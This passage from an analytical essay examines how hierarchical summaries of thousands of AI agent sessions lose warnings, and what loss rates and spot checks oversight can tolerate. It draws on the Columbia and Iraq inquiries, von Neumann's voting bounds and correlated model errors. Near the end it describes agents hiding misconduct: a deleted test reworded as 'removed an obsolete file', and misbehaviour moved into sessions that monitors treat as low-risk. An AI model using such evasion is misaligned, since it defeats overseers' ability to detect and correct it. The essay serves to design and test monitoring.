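On January 24, the engineers briefed the manager of the mission's technical support office, who briefed the mission's management team the same day. He told the team that the tiles might have significant damage, that the analysis was unfinished, and that the size, location and angle of the impact were very uncertain. But he reported that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He did not mention the 640-fold difference, which was a reason to doubt the program itself. The team's chair then restated the conclusion as no "safety of flight" issue and treated the damage as a matter for repairs after landing.

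In three steps and within a day, the qualification went from a specific reason for doubt to general uncertainty and then to nothing. The board concluded that explanations and supporting evidence tend to disappear as information moves from analysts to senior leaders. This could happen without anyone lying, because each person passed on what seemed to be the main point.

Rereading the slides might have revealed the gap in the test data but could not have shown the condition of the wing. Engineers had also asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which would have been new evidence from outside the reporting chain, but managers did not obtain them.

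### Layers of judgment about Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programs, called a National Intelligence Estimate. After the invasion, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) compared the estimate with the underlying intelligence reports. It found that most of the major key judgments either overstated the reports or were not supported by them. In a few significant cases, the committee blamed a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgments.

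Satellite images showed trucks at Iraqi weapons depots, including a type that analysts associated with chemical munitions. The analysts inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, then used the apparent movement as evidence that it had resumed production and enlarged its stocks. Those later judgments depended on what the trucks were carrying, but they did not convey how doubtful that was.

As with the four borrowers, the probabilities multiply. If analysts were 70% sure of each of three steps, from the trucks to new production to larger stocks, and had no other evidence, their chance of being right about the whole chain would be only 34%. A reader who saw only the last step would think that chance was 70%.

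A public version of the classified estimate, released the same month, left out another qualification. The classified text put the stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons but acknowledged that the agencies had little specific information about it. The public version said only that Iraq probably had a few hundred metric tons. Inspectors found no such stockpile after the invasion. The committee concluded that removing caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

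In both inquiries, the reports kept a general expression of doubt but dropped the specific reason for it. The *Columbia* managers heard that there was a lot of uncertainty, but not that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests. The public read that Iraq "probably" had a stockpile, but not that the agencies knew little about it. Two cases don't establish a rule, but the loss matters because an overseer who reads only "probably" doesn't know what to check.

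### Why inquiries can't supply error rates

Inquiries like these follow serious failures, so they can show how a warning was lost but not how often this happens. According to the *Columbia* board, foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle missions with usable images, and all the earlier missions that lost foam had survived it. Managers may have received equally incomplete reports after some of those flights, but no accident prompted anyone to look for the missing qualification.

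Investigators also already know which detail mattered. The managers saw the foam strike as one of many issues on a mission, and a report that included every qualification about every issue would have been too long to use. To judge whether the engineers and managers generally chose badly, someone would have to examine a random sample of reports, including those about flights that went well.

The Senate committee came closer to measuring a rate, because it checked all the major key judgments in the estimate instead of only one that had failed. Its result describes that document well but is weak evidence about intelligence reports in general, because the committee chose the document after its main conclusions had proved wrong.

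### Comparing people with models

The workplace studies suggest that concern for their careers affects what people report. Training that rewarded apparent success may give models a similar bias toward good news, even though they have no careers to protect. The human studies can't show how strong any such bias is in a model.

Human chains are also hard to repeat. Someone who has summarized a record will remember it the second time, so researchers need new people for every run. A model can summarize the same record 100 times without remembering earlier attempts, but repeated runs mainly reveal losses that vary by chance. If a model consistently overlooks the same kind of warning, all 100 summaries will omit it.

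Participants in the triclosan chains kept different facts but often shared the same bias, so ten reporters would probably cover more facts than one without giving a more balanced picture. The same might be true of a mix of models.

People can explain afterward what they left out and why, and investigators rely heavily on interviewing them. The answers may be self-serving or wrong, as Bartlett's subjects showed when they were content with inaccurate retellings, but they can point to evidence that nobody wrote down. An agent whose history has been compacted may no longer have this information. If someone saved its full log, though, the log can show what the agent did in far more detail than most human organizations record.

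The available numbers don't show whether people or models lose more information. People kept about 80% of the details per retelling in two experiments, and models kept about 93% of three rules in each of the later compactions on ProgramBench. But the people worked from memory while the models had the text in front of them, and the items differed in number and kind. A fair comparison would give people and models the same agent sessions, planted problems, number of levels and length limit.

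## What error rate per level oversight can tolerate

If each level of the tree for 8,000 sessions loses 5% of what it receives, an overseer can still learn from the final page whether most agents finished their work. But the final page would omit a single database deletion about one time in five. An overseer therefore has to decide which question the summary must answer before setting an acceptable error rate.

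### One event in one session

The survival formula also gives the highest loss rate each level can have when only one session mentions an event. For the event to have a 95% chance of surviving four levels, each level must keep it with a probability of at least the fourth root of 0.95, or 98.7%, which allows a loss rate of 1.3% per level. A 99% chance allows 0.25% per level. For targets this high, dividing the total allowed loss by the number of levels gives nearly the same answer.

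The levels can share the allowance unequally. Anthropic reported 98% completeness for its level 1 summaries, which would use up two of the five percentage points and leave a loss of about 1% for each of the three levels above. The 99% target would then be impossible to meet, even with perfect merging.

A decision that depends on several such items requires a lower rate. For a 95% chance that ten items all arrive, each level can lose only 0.13% of them, assuming losses are independent.

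The limit for false statements is even stricter if nobody checks them. Suppose the final summary has 20 statements and the overseer wants a 95% chance that the record supports them all. Each level could then distort only 0.06% of the statements it passes on. But an overseer can trace 20 statements back to the record, so a tree with a much higher distortion rate may still be usable. Tracing the summary's statements doesn't reveal what was omitted, so the loss rate has to be low without relying on later checks.

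### A fact that many sessions report

Higher error rates are acceptable when the same fact appears in many places. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a software update broke a login page, and many agents independently found the answer. Each session summary contains a yes or no answer. Each merge combines three summaries and outputs the majority answer, except that with probability e it outputs the opposite.

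Let p be the probability that an incoming summary is wrong. Exactly two of the three are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The merged summary is wrong if it repeats a wrong majority or reverses a correct one, which gives:

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If e is 5% and session summaries are also wrong 5% of the time, the error rate is 5.7% at level 2, 5.8% at level 3 and 5.9% at level 4. It stays at 5.9% at all higher levels because each merge corrects old errors as fast as it adds new ones.

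John von Neumann derived this formula in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) to find out whether unreliable parts could make a reliable computer. If e is below 1/6, the error settles at ½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))). If e is 1/6 or above, the error drifts toward 50%, and the final answer becomes as uninformative as a coin toss.

He also showed that without a vote, when a single yes or no passes from one unreliable part to the next, the error after L steps is ½(1 − (1 − 2e)^L). The table compares the two arrangements.

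| Error per level | One report, 4 levels | One report, 10 levels | Majority of three, 4 levels | Majority of three, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 17% | 33% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 45% | 14% | 15% |
| 20% | 44% | 50% | 33% | 42% |

For a final error of at most 5% at any depth, e can be as high as 4.3%, more than three times the loss that a single event allows. More inputs raise the limit. With a majority of 19 independent summaries, close to the example tree's fan-in of 20, the threshold rises from 1/6 to about 36%. However, the final error can't be lower than e, because nothing corrects the last summarizer's errors.

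Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that if three-input parts fail at a rate of 1/6 or more, no way of combining the inputs preserves the answer through an unlimited number of levels. Below that rate, a suitable design can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, provided that every part fails independently at a constant and precisely known rate. If the parts' failure rates are known only to stay within some upper bound, the guarantee they cite covers bounds only up to 8.4%. Passing one fact upward by majority requires only an upper bound, since a lower failure rate can only help.

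A majority vote is also the wrong way to summarize rare events. If one of 20 sessions deleted a database, the other 19 summaries correctly don't mention it, and a summarizer that follows the majority will leave out the deletion. Von Neumann's calculation applies only when all the inputs should agree. When the inputs describe different things and the merged statement needs all of them to be right, the best general bound on its error is the sum of the inputs' error rates plus e, so errors keep growing.

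Counts can tolerate even more loss than votes. In the earlier example, 12 of a user's 40 sessions contained an unusual file request, which raised the odds of wrongdoing by a factor of about 470. If level 1 missed a random 20% of these requests, about ten would remain, which would still raise the odds by a factor of about 190 and bring the probability of wrongdoing to about one in six. This tolerance still depends on choosing the warning sign in advance and counting it separately for each user.

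### When the reports share their errors

The majority calculation assumes that errors are independent. Von Neumann called it "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the system, but used the simpler assumption. In a summary tree, the same model usually writes every summary from the same instructions. If the agents' description of a login test misleads one summarizer, it will probably mislead the others too.

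When summarizers share errors, the error rate has a floor that adding more summaries can't lower. If a misleading description causes every summarizer to make the same mistake in 3% of cases, the final answer is wrong at least 3% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives such a floor for equally accurate models whose errors depend partly on a common hidden factor. If each model is right 95% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote of infinitely many models is still wrong 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, it is wrong about 4% of the time.

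Real models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy. The task was not summarization, but the result suggests that 20 matching summaries should not be counted as 20 separate confirmations.

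### Fewer levels

The example tree has four levels because each merge takes 20 summaries. The smallest fan-in that reduces the tree to three levels is 90, which turns 8,000 session summaries into 89 and then one. The target of 95% survival then allows a loss of 1.7% per level, only slightly more than the 1.3% allowed with four levels.

Wider merges may also lose more. At a 5% loss per level, 81% of single events get through four levels, and three levels do better only if they lose less than 6.6% each. Level 1 reads one session in either design, so its loss should stay at 5%. The two wide merges can then lose up to 7.4% each before three levels do worse than four.

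Nobody has measured this trade-off for summaries of agents' work, but Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested something similar in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that all the models could classify correctly one at a time. Success rates fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200, and were below 20% for every model at 2,000.

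Success rates depended more on the number of items than on the length of the text. Adding irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the length barely changed the rates. The models also rarely warned of problems. When a model had to classify every item, it skipped some of them in 171 runs, and it suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs.

A fan-in of 90 is in the range where performance declines slightly. The test may also exaggerate the problem for summaries, because one mistake makes an exact total wrong, so a 60% success rate with 50 items could come from a 1% error rate per item. But Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to summarization, so an overseer would have to measure how much both designs lose before choosing the wider one.

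Removing a level also does nothing about limited space, because the final page still has room for only ten important items.

### Two summarizers for each text

Another option is to have two models summarize the same text and pass on anything that either includes. If each misses 5% of important items and the misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of them, which is the loss per level that the 99% target allows. If half the misses are shared, at least 2.5% of important items are lost at each level, however many summarizers are used. Using two at every level would then raise the share of important items that survive four levels from 81% to about 90%.

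*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that different models miss many of the same facts. It compared which facts 13 models kept when they summarized medical abstracts, research papers and meeting transcripts. Repeated runs of one model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from different families often agreed as closely as models from the same family. The models' choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly, although the experts often disagreed with each other too. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study measured agreement on all the facts in a text, which may differ from agreement on which important ones to leave out.

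Two models that each miss a share m of items will both miss a given item with probability m² + r·m(1 − m), where r is the correlation between their misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations for models that judged which of two answers was better. The last column below applies its figures to summarizers that each miss 5% of items.

| Models compared | Correlation between errors | Items both would miss |
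|---|---|---|
| Independent models, for comparison | 0 | 0.25% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Small open models | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, in pairs | 0.56 | 2.9% |

The three leading models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared more of their errors than the weaker models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more errors in common. It found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found little difference between same-company and cross-company pairs of leading models. Adding a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

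A weaker model may be the better second summarizer if its misses overlap less with those of the first. If it misses 15% of items, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first summarizer's, both would miss 1.3% of items. That is less than half the share that two leading models would both miss at a correlation of 0.56. This estimate assumes that the correlations for judging answers also apply to summarizing, which nobody has tested.

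Keeping everything that either summarizer includes prevents omissions better than a majority vote does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models erred on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. There was no way to tell from the quiz which model that was, but an overseer who finds an event in only one of two summaries can look it up in the record.

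The drawback is that the next level receives up to twice as much text, including both models' false statements. Giving the summarizers different instructions might help more than using different models. For example, one could report what the agent finished while the other looks only for skipped checks and broken rules.

### Sending alarms straight to a person

An alarm at the lowest level, as in Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, sends serious cases directly to a person, so they can't be lost in later summaries. If the alarm catches 95% of serious events, the overseer learns of 95%, compared with 81% if every level of the tree loses 5%.

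The ordinary tree can still catch some events that the alarm misses. If the two fail independently, together they miss fewer than 1% of events. If the level 1 summarizer also misses half of the events that the alarm misses, together they miss about 3%.

False alarms limit this approach. With 8,000 sessions and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a person receives about 80 false alarms. If only one session contains a serious event, about 1% of the alarms are correct, and checking them at ten minutes each takes more than 13 hours. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the work to about 80 minutes. Even the best monitor that Sun and colleagues tested raised a false alarm in 16% of harmless sessions. However, those monitors were looking for decisions that a user should confirm, which are harder to define than a deleted database.

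A second model can screen the alarms before a person sees them. If it removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the person receives about eight false alarms, and 90% of serious events still reach them. The two models form a short hierarchy, and the second may dismiss cases that the first barely flagged.

If no one has time to read each alarm as it arrives, software can copy the alarms unchanged to the top of the final report, as it did with users' constraints in the compaction experiments. Later summarizers then can't drop or reword them. Neither method helps with a distributed signal, because no single session would set off an alarm.

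### How many spot checks are enough

An overseer who relies on a low loss rate needs evidence for it. In the simplest test, a person takes an important item from a level's input and looks for it in the output. If n independent checks find no loss, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 1,200 checks with no loss to show that a level loses less than 0.25% of important items, and about 235 to show that it loses less than 1.3%.

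If exactly one check finds a loss, about 1,900 checks are needed to support the same claim of 0.25%. A good summarizer could easily fail the first test, because one that loses only 0.1% of items has a 70% chance of losing at least one in 1,200 checks.

Tracking items all the way up the tree takes fewer checks than testing each level separately. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of items survive all four levels, a tester needs to track about 300 items and find that every one reaches the top. Testing each level to the 0.25% standard would take 4,800 checks. The shorter test doesn't show where items are lost, but it directly measures the overall survival rate, which is what the overseer needs to know.

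If one session in 100 contains something important, the 8,000 sessions contain only 80 examples, so the tester has to plant most of the items. Planting 300 at once would overfill a final page with room for ten, so the tester should plant one at a time. Each trial then requires rewriting only four summaries, one at each level above the planted item, or 1,200 summaries across all 300 trials. The result applies only to items like the planted ones.

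A person can also look for bad sessions directly by reading a random sample. Suppose 10 of the 8,000 sessions contain misconduct that the summaries omit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the person has to read about 2,070 sessions, roughly a quarter of the total. If they recognize misconduct only 80% of the time, the number rises to about 2,600.

| Bad sessions among 8,000 | Sessions to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
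|---|---|
| 1 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 2,070 |
| 100 | 235 |

Good targeting reduces the number of sessions that need to be read. If each bad session has a 50% chance of being among the 800 that look riskiest, reading a random 415 of those 800 would be enough to find at least one of the ten. The saving disappears if an agent knows what looks risky and misbehaves in other sessions, so some checks should still be drawn at random from all sessions.

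Estimating how common something is takes much less reading. A random sample of 385 sessions is enough to estimate the share with failed tests to within five percentage points, 95% of the time, so an overseer can answer this kind of question without the summary tree.

Models could do some of the checking. *OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records. For each sentence in the record, it estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the content and checks whether the summary contains it. If the content is likely to be included but missing, the sentence is marked as a possible omission. The system uses clinicians' past summaries to learn what they include. Overseers of agents rarely have such an archive, and a checker trained on one would tend to overlook whatever people had habitually left out.

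### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano raised the general problem in 2016 while discussing his plan to build capable systems out of many weaker agents. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing badly and one failure ruins the result, the combination fails about 10% of the time. Repeating the process could soon make failure almost certain. He called the missing step *reliability amplification*, a way to turn an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often.

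In his proposal, three copies of an agent discuss a decision, and each suggests an action. They vote on which suggestions are acceptable, and a program picks at random from those with the most approval. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing, two or more fail 0.03% of the time. When only one fails, the other two can outvote it if they recognize each other's suggestions as good.

A simple majority vote would drop a rare event that only one of three summarizers notices, such as a deleted test. Discussion could solve this problem, because that summarizer can point the others to the line in the log, and they can change their votes.

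But good summaries of the same session can differ widely, so the copies can't just look for matching text. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, no procedure reduces the failure rate below 1%. In a summary chain, the copies would also have to agree on one running summary that any of them could continue from.

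Amplification has to remove failures faster than merging spreads them. Suppose one corrupted summary is enough to corrupt a merge of 20, and a majority vote then decides among three independent copies of each merge. A failure rate of 0.05% rises to about 1% in the merge and falls to 0.03% after the vote, so it shrinks from level to level. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to about 2% and falls only to 0.12%, so it grows. The break-even point is about 0.08%, far stricter than von Neumann's 1/6, because any one of the 20 inputs can corrupt the merge.

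The main objection is that failures may be more likely on some inputs than on others. A 5% failure rate could mean that the agent has a 5% chance of missing each item, or that it always misses the same 5% of items. A majority vote among three copies reduces the failure rate to 0.7% in the first case but leaves it at 5% in the second. If an input fools each copy 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65%. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

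An agent that wants to hide something can create these inputs. It might describe a deleted test as "removed an obsolete file", knowing that summarizers tend to accept such descriptions. Errors can also end up in blind spots without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization leaves agents with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared weights and training data may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai likewise argue that combining AI safety measures helps only to the extent that they don't fail together.

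Measured loss rates don't cover such errors. But having a person read random sessions from the record still works, as long as the agent can't predict which sessions the person will read and the person recognizes misconduct when they see it.

### Rates and checks for common questions

The table assumes 8,000 sessions, four levels and a target of 95% unless stated otherwise.

| Oversight question | Tolerable rate | Check needed |
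|---|---|---|
| Did a rare event happen in any session? | 1.3% loss per level | 59 planted events, all of which reach the top |
| The same question, with a 99% target | 0.25% loss per level | 300 planted events, all of which reach the top |
| Does the report include all of ten critical items? | 0.13% loss per level | About 585 planted items, all of which reach the top |
| Does the record support all 20 statements in the report? | 0.06% distortion per level, or more if someone traces the statements | Tracing all 20 statements to the record |
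| Is a yes-or-no fact true, if many sessions report it? | 4.3% wrong answers per level, with three independent inputs to each merge | Known cases that show how often summarizers make the same mistake |
| Does a user's activity show a known pattern? | About 20% loss at level 1 in the example, if software adds the counts | Planted warning signs, and a check that the counts are grouped by user |
| Does any session need attention now? | 5% missed events and 0.1% false alarms at level 1 | 59 planted events that all set off the alarm, and a person to read every alarm |
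| How common is a routine problem? | No limit, because the overseer can skip the summaries | 385 randomly chosen sessions |
| Is there misconduct that nobody anticipated or that an agent is hiding? | No measured rate is sufficient | Random reading of the record: 2,070 sessions if ten are bad, 7,600 if one is |
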